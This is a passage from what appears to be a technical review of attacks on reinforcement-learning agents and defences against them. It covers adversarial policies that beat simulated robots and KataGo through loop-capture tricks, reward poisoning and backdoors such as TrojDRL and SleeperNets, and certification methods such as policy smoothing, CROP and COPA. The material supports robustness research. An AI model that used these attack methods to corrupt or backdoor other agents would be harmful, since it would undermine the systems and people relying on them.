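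Developers can also screen the rewards. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) protected an agent that controls a wireless network by limiting the size of rewards and filtering out statistically unusual ones. They report that this maintained the network's performance under attack. The method is also fast, whereas they describe many defences with theoretical guarantees as needing heavy computation or access to several environments.

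Such a filter might stop the attacks on Hopper, where each change was about six times what a good policy earns in a step. It might also catch SleeperNets, which sometimes needs very large corrections. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who looks for outliers could detect them. But a limit on size would not stop TrojDRL, which uses only rewards of 1 and −1, both within the normal range for its games. Flipped human preferences are even harder to filter out, because each judgement has only two possible values and people often disagree honestly.

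## Experiments with opponents trained to exploit an agent

An attacker needs access to an agent's sensors or training data to falsify its observations or rewards. But many agents share their surroundings with other people and programs, which can change what the agent observes through ordinary actions, without that access. For example, a driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by pulling out in front of the car, and a trader can change the market data a trading agent receives by placing misleading orders.

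Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested how much damage an attacker can do with an adversarial policy. Such a policy controls another participant and is trained to make one particular victim fail, using only legal actions.

### Training against a frozen victim

In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. Like the learned attackers on observations, an attacker who faces a fixed policy π_v can treat the victim as part of the environment:

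P_attacker(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here, a is the attacker's action and b is the victim's. The attacker needs only black-box access, since it can learn by playing the victim repeatedly. Assuming a fixed victim is often realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

Suppose the victim in a game of rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent trained to exploit it should learn to play paper every time, the best reply, which wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. Always playing paper is a terrible strategy in general, but training against this victim won't correct it.

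Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of each game. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games, and an attacker in the same role won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a football penalty shoot-out, the attacker playing goalkeeper never stood up either.

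### The blinded victim

The attacker might have won by getting in the runner's way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent, by replacing the opponent's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The opponent's body was still there and could still block the runner. These are the blockers' win rates:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
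|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to exploit the runner | 86% | 1% at most |

As expected, blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against the attacker. This is strong evidence that the attacker won by influencing what the runner saw. The attack therefore resembles a falsified observation, except that the observation is accurate, since the opponent really is lying on the ground in that position.

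The attackers won by finding particular positions that made the victims fail, not just by behaving in unfamiliar ways. Opponents that moved at random or not at all were also unfamiliar, but they won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo tasks. Recordings of the victims' networks showed that the attackers caused patterns of activity that were very rare in normal games, but random opponents caused patterns almost as rare.

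The penalty shoot-out is weaker evidence because part of the attacker's success there required no attack. Random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of games, presumably because kickers sometimes miss on their own.

Sumo wrestling was harder to exploit because an attacker that lies down loses at once. The attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker, but against two other victims attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Attackers did even worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls only 15 of the numbers the victim observes, instead of 24. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

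Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker unless its training also included normal games. Even then, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining seems to have removed the confusion but left the runner vulnerable to this more ordinary tactic.

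### How KataGo chooses a move

These robots were far from expert, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it.

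KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations. It starts from the current position and steps repeatedly to the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. The score of a move is

average value + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

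where the average value covers all the positions examined so far after that move, p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of positions examined after it, N is the number examined from the current point onwards, and α is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same kind of rule to pick the moves that are worst for KataGo. Each position it adds is called a visit. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

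Suppose α = 1 and N = 101. Move A has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.68. Move B has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.05 and one visit, so its score is 0.5 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.75. The search visits B next, although B's average value is lower so far. If the network had given B a probability of only 0.001, B's score would be 0.505 and the search would not return to it until much later. Search can therefore correct some of the network's mistakes, but the network still influences which moves the search explores and what values it assigns to the positions where it stops.

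Without search, KataGo plays at roughly the level of a weak professional. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

### A search designed for one opponent

An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it would reject a trap that any competent player can see, even if this victim always falls into it. Wang and colleagues changed the search so that, at the victim's turns, it queries the victim's network and samples a move from the probabilities the network outputs. This requires gray-box access, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of the program.

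The basic version models the victim as if it did no search. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the basic version.

The attacker's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. At first it would have lost every game against the full program and learned little, so it began by training against early public versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Later in training, KataGo also used more and more search visits per move. The attacker learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

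### The passing attack, and what happens when an agent can't pass

The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest. KataGo then passed, as if the game were already won. The attacker passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo received no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones.

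Human players would have agreed to remove those stones, and KataGo would have won. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used, and they had switched off its options for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points, but one move later it lost by about 86.

A little search, 32 visits, was enough to protect KataGo from both versions of this attack. With 8 visits, it lost 15% of games to the basic version and 88% to the version that modelled KataGo's search.

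Wang and colleagues also built a defence that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, which confirms that it had been winning by getting KataGo to pass too early.

Taking away an action can create a new weakness, though. Some positions contain an area where whichever player moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one such position, KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The version that wasn't allowed to pass had to play in that area and lost by 25.5. Another attacker learned to set up these positions consistently. It beat the restricted version but lost to the ordinary one.

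### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the version that couldn't pass early. This one found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a closed loop, surrounds the loop, and captures it. The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
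| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the version that couldn't pass early, and the last two are for ordinary KataGo. Ordinary KataGo did no better at 4,096 visits, where it lost 97.3% of games. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games to a much weaker program while using more than an hour of computation per move on a high-end home computer.

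Training the attacker took about 2,200 days on a V100, a type of graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training lowers the figure to 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained for about half as long, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

Once the program had found the attack, people could copy it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server. He also beat that program after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. Other players have used the same strategy against several other Go programs. The attacking program did less well against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against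 Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though even the best humans almost never beat either one.

### How the losing position develops

Wang and colleagues describe one game move by move. KataGo, using 1,600 visits, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, because the attacker had opened badly. At move 20, the attacker began to build a small group that looked dead, and KataGo gradually surrounded it with a loop of stones. Over more than 100 moves, starting at move 74, the attacker used the small group to help encircle that loop. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it didn't play the move, and after that the loop could not be saved.

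In games that the attacker wins, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the group.

The share of the loss assigned to each of KataGo's moves depends on the reference policy used in the performance difference lemma. A strong human who took over from KataGo at any time before move 189 would have won, so with that human as the reference, almost all of the loss is assigned to the final failure to rescue the loop. The hundred or so moves that built the trap then look harmless, but only because this comparison assumes good play at the end. KataGo reliably misses such rescues, so its real chance of beating this opponent was only a few per cent from the first move.

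More search helps KataGo detect the danger earlier. In each of ten games that KataGo lost to an early version of the attacker, an expert identified the last position where it could still have escaped. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits.

The attacker adapted to this as it trained against stronger searches. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape. When the fully trained attacker faced KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The longer delay makes the mistake harder to detect because the search has to look further ahead to find the capture. In five positions taken from games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo didn't find the right move even with a billion visits.

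To help identify the cause, Wang and colleagues took positions with a loop and changed the colour or place of one or two stones. This broke the loop but barely affected the score, the best move or which groups were safe. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically, so the loop itself matters, much as seeing the opponent mattered in the experiment with the blinded runner.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

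In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained loops. This worked well against the original attacker, which eventually lost all 50 games in one test with KataGo at only 32 visits. But after further training against a defended network, the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this defence or two others could withstand new attackers. The compute column below compares the attacker's total training, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the victim's:

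| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
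| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, found separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, found separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

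In the gift attack, the attacker induces KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a place where the rule against repeating a board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. Unlike the December 2023 cyclic attack, it doesn't use a loop. KataGo's developer added hand-made positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

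Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker, which learned to build a larger, oblong loop. The retraining took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. Most of the computation in the table's 9% figure went into earlier attackers, which later researchers can reuse.

In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, but each time the researchers could train another attacker to beat it, at least when KataGo used little search.

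The attacks were variations on one idea, with some attackers building a big group inside the loop and others a tiny one. A person who knew how to beat one of them would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less separately. The defended version was also weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo won 66% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

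The defence did make some attacks harder. Two attackers trained without access to the intermediate rounds won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this defence might work if varied attacks could be generated with less computation.

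KataGo and the other programs that Wang and colleagues beat used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails when the group forms a loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of top human players.

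At 512 visits, the transformer still lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. After retraining, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The compute figure of 467% overstates what it took to adapt the attack to the transformer, because it includes the original attack on KataGo. The retraining alone took about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. But the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, so the experiment doesn't show how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

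### Is narrow self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues regard the narrow range of opponents in self-play as a likely cause of the weakness. Self-play gives KataGo little incentive to build a strange, losing position around a loop, so it doesn't learn to evaluate one. Real training explores only a small part of the game, whereas an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

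The transformer result shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, though convolution may still contribute to it. A network that can relate distant points might still learn the same local rule if that rule works in nearly all of its training games. A larger transformer with more training might learn a better rule.

The failure of the defences suggests that a lack of examples isn't the whole explanation either. Tseng and colleagues note that KataGo saw many positions in which a loop decided the game, yet didn't learn a concept that amateurs pick up easily. The problem may lie in how these networks generalise, whatever games they train on.

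All the programs in these comparisons learned from AlphaZero-style self-play, so the experiments can't separate its effect from that of deep learning in general. A better test would be to train the same network against a varied population of opponents and then attack it with the same effort. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program in a league of this kind, and Tseng and colleagues suggest similar methods for Go. If a program trained this way still lost to the loops, narrow self-play would be a much less convincing explanation.

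The May 2024 network was the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Volunteers were still training KataGo in 2026, and its site added strong new networks that March and April. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers. These improvements don't show whether the new networks resist cyclic attacks. The official ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and a weakness they all share would hardly affect the results.

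### An attack or just good play?

Any imperfect player can be beaten, and competitors normally study their opponents' habits. If Wang and colleagues had simply trained a stronger Go program than KataGo, its wins would not have revealed any special weakness in KataGo.

They therefore looked for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but a novice on the research team beat the attacking program by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacking program also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu.

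The Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, can't describe the attacking program's strength. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the best human. Winning 97.3% of games against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would put the attacking program above 5,100. Yet the program loses to novices, which a player with that rating should never do.

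The novice comparison is imperfect because the attacker modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo, and a better model of human play might have improved its results. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, since the attacker also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits also didn't improve its results against KataGo, whereas a program that won through general skill should benefit from looking further ahead.

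Tseng and colleagues propose another test, under which an agent is "human-robust" if it never loses in a situation where a person of ordinary skill could have stepped in and reliably won. By this standard KataGo has a defect, even though it is far better than an amateur at nearly everything else. An amateur who replaced it for a few moves during the cyclic attack could save the game by capturing the small group inside the loop. Losing to a truly stronger Go program would not count as a defect, because the amateur would only make things worse.

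The results from the robot games are more mixed. The runner does better than the blinded runner against normal opponents, but the attacker beats the runner and loses to the blinded runner, which is clearly non-transitive. The kneeling sumo wrestler is closer to ordinary play, since holding a stable position is a sensible way to win at sumo. The later blockers that tripped the retrained runner are also closer to ordinary play.

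### Teammates and third parties

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect player is guaranteed at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does, so an agent that does worse must be making mistakes. Gleave and colleagues limited their study to such games because the guarantee disappears when agents need each other's cooperation. For example, even an ideal driver can't get home on time if the surrounding cars block its way.

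The same problem arises when the attacker controls only bystanders, as in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The victim's return could drop because the bystanders confused the victim or because they left it no better action to take.

The delivery robot example shows the difference. If another vehicle parks on the bridge, the robot has to go by road and its return falls from 9 to 7.29. No policy could do better, so retraining the robot would not help. If the vehicle instead drives back and forth on the far bank, and the sight of it makes the robot step sideways into the river, the return falls to −9. The bridge stays open in this case, so the whole loss of 18 comes from a weakness in the robot. Blinding the robot to the other vehicle, as Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner, would distinguish the two cases because it would restore the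 robot's return only in the second.

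## Guarantees computed for particular trained agents

After each new defence, KataGo beat the attackers it had trained against, but Tseng and colleagues could usually train a new attacker that beat it. A certificate would end this cycle because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. It is a computed guarantee that no attack within stated limits can change an agent's action, or push its return below a stated level.

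A failed attack gives no such assurance. The Ant robot with the smoothness penalty held up well against other attacks until PA-AD reduced its return to −1,296. A valid certificate for that agent and perturbation radius could not have guaranteed a higher return, even if it had been computed before PA-AD existed.

The loss bound for SA-MDPs also covers every attack, but it must allow for the worst possible task. Certificates can be tighter because they use a particular agent's network or its results in test episodes, but they still don't cover attacks outside their limits. Most of the methods below assume a limit on how far an attacker can falsify observations, so they don't cover opponents like KataGo's, who change the true state through legal moves.

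### Why a guarantee on actions doesn't protect the return

The simplest certificate guarantees that no perturbation within radius ε of a given observation changes the agent's action at that step. If this holds at every step of an episode in a task without randomness, the attacker can't change the agent's actions, so the return stays the same.

The argument fails as soon as the attacker can change one action. Suppose a developer of the delivery robot shows that perturbations of 0.6 can't make it step sideways on the bridge but might change its choice at the fork. Taking the road lowers the return only from 9 to 7.29. But the developer checked only the states along the robot's usual route, which doesn't include the road. An attacker may be able to make the robot crash on the road, so the certificates for the bridge put no useful limit on the total loss.

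The share of steps with a certificate is therefore a poor predictor of the return. In the task where a mistake at the first of 100 steps loses the whole episode, an agent could have certificates for the other 99 steps and still lose it.

### Smoothing a policy with random noise

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) bounds the return directly, without requiring any single action to stay the same. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action. The attacker can change observations at any steps, as long as the L2 norm of all its changes over the episode, taken together, is at most B.

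The method adapts randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying image classifiers. When the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original image look much like noisy copies of the altered one. The classifier's answers therefore can't differ much on average between the two. If it gives some answer with probability p on noisy copies of the original, it gives that answer on noisy copies of the altered image with probability at least

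Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

This argument assumes that the attacker chooses its change before the noise is drawn, and so moves the centre of the bell curve by a fixed amount. But in an episode, the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise in its first observation. The attacker might then push the second observation in the same direction as that noise. The noisy observations would no longer form a bell curve around one shifted point, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

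Kumar and colleagues repair the proof in three steps:

1. They replace an attacker that makes random choices with one that follows a fixed rule. At least one sequence of its random choices must do as much damage as the average, so this loses nothing.
2. They consider the end of the episode, with everything earlier held fixed. Because the noise has the same shape in every direction, the worst-case damage depends only on how much budget remains, and not on its direction or how the attacker divides it between steps. They can therefore move the last part of the budget one step earlier without changing the worst-case bound.
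3. They repeat this until the whole budget falls on a single number in the first observation. An attacker who spends everything at once has no chance to adapt, so the classifier formula applies again.

The formula therefore also holds for adaptive attackers. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of noisy episodes when nobody attacks it. Its guaranteed success rate under attack is:

| Attacker's budget B | Guaranteed success rate |
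|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 87% |
| σ | 74% |
| 2σ | 36% |
| 3σ | 9% |

More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the task harder and lowers the 95% success rate. To certify an average score instead of a success rate, the developer applies the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combines the results. The developer has to run many noisy episodes but doesn't need a model of the task or access to the network's internals. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per agent, which gave guarantees with 95% confidence.

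The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because an attacker can achieve exactly this bound in a certain one-step game. But it can be very pessimistic for tasks where mistakes have limited effects. The method gave useful guarantees on a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically after about 100 steps, but not on the full game, which continues until one side has 21 points.

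This is because the proof allows one perturbation to ruin everything that follows, whereas in Pong each new point is nearly a fresh start. To spoil 21 points, an attacker needs a perturbation budget about √21, or 4.6, times as large as for one point. To keep the same guarantee against that budget, the agent would need 4.6 times as much noise in every frame, which is more than it can tolerate.

### Searching every trajectory an attacker could cause

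*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives a guarantee on the return differently, by certifying individual actions and then tracing what could follow from every action it can't rule out. The attacker can change each observation by up to ε in the L2 norm.

The agent averages its action values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the values change slowly as the observation changes. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best two actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, no perturbation smaller than

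(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the agent's choice. With σ = 1, q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, this radius is 0.25. Replacing q₂ with the value of the third-best action gives the radius below which the agent can only take one of its top two actions, and so on.

In Pong, the certified radius rose as the ball moved towards the agent's paddle and was low while the ball moved towards the opponent. When the agent's move hardly matters, all its actions have similar values, so a small perturbation may change its choice. Changing many of the uncertified actions would therefore do little harm, but checking actions one at a time can't show this.

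CROP finds out how much harm they do by building a tree of trajectories:

1. Start with ε = 0 and record the ordinary trajectory and its return.
2. Raise ε to the next value at which some action on the tree might change.
3. Add a branch for that action, run the simulator to see where it leads, and add further branches wherever the same ε might change another action.
4. Take the lowest return on the tree as the guarantee for this ε, then return to step 2.

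Suppose the radius for the delivery robot is 0.5 at the fork, 0.8 on the bridge and 1 on the road. For ε below 0.5, the guaranteed return is 9. From 0.5 up to 0.8, the tree also includes the road, and the guarantee falls to 7.29. Because the road has been checked, the developer can still promise a good return in this range even though the attacker can change an action. At 0.8 and above, the tree includes the step into the river, and the guarantee is −9.

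The size of the tree makes the search difficult. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each step, there are up to 1,024 trajectories over 10 steps and up to about 10⁶⁰ over 200. Many branches never appear because the agent's choice is secure at that step. If rewards are never negative, the search can also skip any branch whose return already exceeds the lowest total found so far. Even so, some searches took four to five days. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for Atari games, but only 10 for CartPole and a highway driving task.

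The guarantee covers one starting state in a simulator without randomness. It also depends on random samples at every state the attacker could affect. Wu and colleagues set the error probability at 5% per state and calculate the overall confidence as 0.95 to the power of the number of such states. With 20 states, the overall confidence is only 36%. Stricter checks would fix this with a fairly small increase in the allowance for sampling error, which less than doubles when the error probability per state is reduced by a factor of 1,000.

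CROP also includes a faster method that smooths whole episodes and bounds, for example, the median return. Wu and colleagues warn that this method doesn't cover adaptive attackers. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does, because changing H observations by up to ε each uses a total budget of at most ε√H.

### Following a whole set of states at once

Developers who want to show that a drone with continuous motor commands can never hit an obstacle can use reachability analysis, which tracks a set containing every state the drone could be in. Smoothing would give them only a probability, and a search can't list infinitely many actions.

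Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, represent these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point that can be reached from a centre by adding several fixed vectors, each scaled by any factor from −1 to 1. A box is a simple example. The analysis begins with the possible starting states, adds every permitted false reading, and passes the result through the agent's network to get a set of possible actions. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set of possible next states, and repeats these steps until the end of the episode. If no set of states touches the obstacle, no permitted attack can cause a collision.

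The network's linear layers turn one zonotope exactly into another, but the nonlinear functions between them have to be approximated. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, the zonotope method encloses the output in a band from 0.5z to 0.5z + 0.5. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the band allows anything up to 0.5. Computing the exact set of outputs takes too long for large networks, so the method uses this looser band, and the resulting error can build up from one time step to the next.

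Suppose a robot starts within 0.1 metres of its path, and an attacker can shift its position reading by 0.1. At each step the robot corrects half of the deviation it sees. Its largest possible deviation at the next step is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, so it never strays further than that. The table gives the largest deviation in metres that three methods of analysis would allow:

| Step | True maximum | Position and action treated separately | Link kept, slack of 20% | Link kept, slack of 60% |
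|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 11.4 | 0.16 | 1.06 |

The first method records a range of positions and a range of corrections, but doesn't record which correction goes with which position. It therefore includes cases where the robot is far to the right and steers further right, which can't happen. With a wall 1 metre from the path, the method fails to rule out a collision by step 5.

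Zonotopes can keep the link between position and action, but each step may still add slack. If the slack is 20% of the current deviation, the bound multiplies old deviations by 0.7 at each step and levels off at 0.17. If it is 60%, the factor is 1.1, so the bound keeps growing even though the robot is stable, and the collision check fails at step 10.

### Training an agent that is easier to verify

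Wendl and colleagues reduce this widening during training. At each step, they pass the whole set of permitted observations through the agent's network and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. One version also penalises the critic's outputs. The smoothness penalty has a similar aim, but Wendl and colleagues' method penalises the same kind of set that the verifier will later use.

They tested the method on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two simulated drones, using small networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They could verify these agents for perturbation radii up to nine times larger than for agents trained by other methods. One drone agent, trained with a radius of 0.1, could still be verified as stable at 0.15. But agents trained with the penalty on actions alone were cautious. The same drone agent approached its target more slowly than an ordinary agent,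 and such cautious agents could perform worse when perturbations were small or absent.

Agents trained against particular attacks did well under those attacks, but their guaranteed returns were no better than after ordinary training. Wendl and colleagues conclude that such training protects only against the attack it uses. That may be true, but a low guarantee can also come from a wide enclosing set. Their own verification times, in seconds, show how much depends on the software:

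| Navigation agent | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 423 | 130 | Failed | Failed |
| Set-based training | 2 | 21 | 4 | 1,903 |

Two programs failed to verify the ordinary agent and two succeeded, so a failure doesn't show that an agent is unsafe. The guaranteed returns can also be lower than the true worst case, because they add up the worst reward in each step's set of states, even if no single trajectory could pass through all those worst states.

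### Certificates against poisoned training data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies agents that learn offline from recorded trajectories, some of which an attacker may have altered. It divides the trajectories into groups, trains a separate policy on each, and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a group based only on its own contents, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy.

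Suppose that 32 of 50 policies vote to brake and 18 vote to accelerate. An attacker who controls six policies can change the vote to 26 against 24, but the agent still brakes. An attacker who controls seven can force a tie. The decision to brake is therefore safe if the attacker adds or removes up to six trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different groups, so the decision is safe against up to three replacements.

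COPA counts altered trajectories, so changing a single reward counts as much as rewriting the whole trajectory. This makes the guarantee very general, but even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can't guarantee that an action will stay the same after 26 changes. BAFFLE altered 10% of its data, which in a set of 1,000 trajectories could mean 100 replacements, each counted as two changes. Splitting the data into more groups raises the limit but leaves each policy less data to learn from.

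Votes can also be pooled over the last few steps. This helped on Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same for a while, but it often didn't help on Breakout or in highway driving.

COPA bounds the return with a tree search like CROP's, which is also limited to one starting state and no randomness. The search works out the possible actions separately at each step, so it can include trajectories that would require the attacker to have corrupted different sets of policies at different steps. This makes the guarantee more pessimistic. The guarantee also assumes that nobody interferes after training, so it doesn't protect the return once an attacker triggers a backdoor.

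### How guarantees compare with attacks

The difference between a guaranteed return and the return under the best available attack shows how much remains unknown. These are some of CROP's guaranteed scores on the first 200 steps of Freeway, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. RadialRL is a method that trains agents to limit their worst-case loss:

| Training method | ε per step (L2) | Noise σ | Guaranteed score |
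|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

An ε of 1.2 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white in every frame. Wu and colleagues also attacked the agents with PGD, which repeats small gradient steps. Over a wide range of ε, the score under attack equalled the guaranteed score. PGD is weaker than the learned attackers described earlier, but where the two scores are equal, no attack within the same limits can lower the score further. On Pong, CROP gave guarantees above zero only for very small perturbations.

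Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing by attacking smoothed and undefended agents with a gradient method that saved its budget for steps where a wrong action looked harmful. On one-point Pong and on CartPole, which lasts up to 200 steps, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their guarantees. Either the guarantees are too pessimistic or the attack was weak, and the experiment can't show which. Attacking a smoothed agent is difficult because each action depends on noise that the attacker can't predict.

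Smoothing scales best to images and large networks, because it needs only test episodes, but its guarantees weaken as episodes get longer. Tree search handles images too, but only over short stretches of a repeatable simulation. Set-based verification can prove that a controller avoids an obstacle, but current tools can't handle the dynamics of simulated walking robots such as Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues could only measure Hopper's returns under random noise and the MAD attack. Their proofs also require the system's equations of motion, which a real drone may not follow exactly.

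## Tests on physical machines and language-model agents

In a simulator, an attacker can usually rewrite the victim's observations at every step. Someone who attacks a real system has to get false information into a sensor, a training file or a document, often without seeing what the victim does next.

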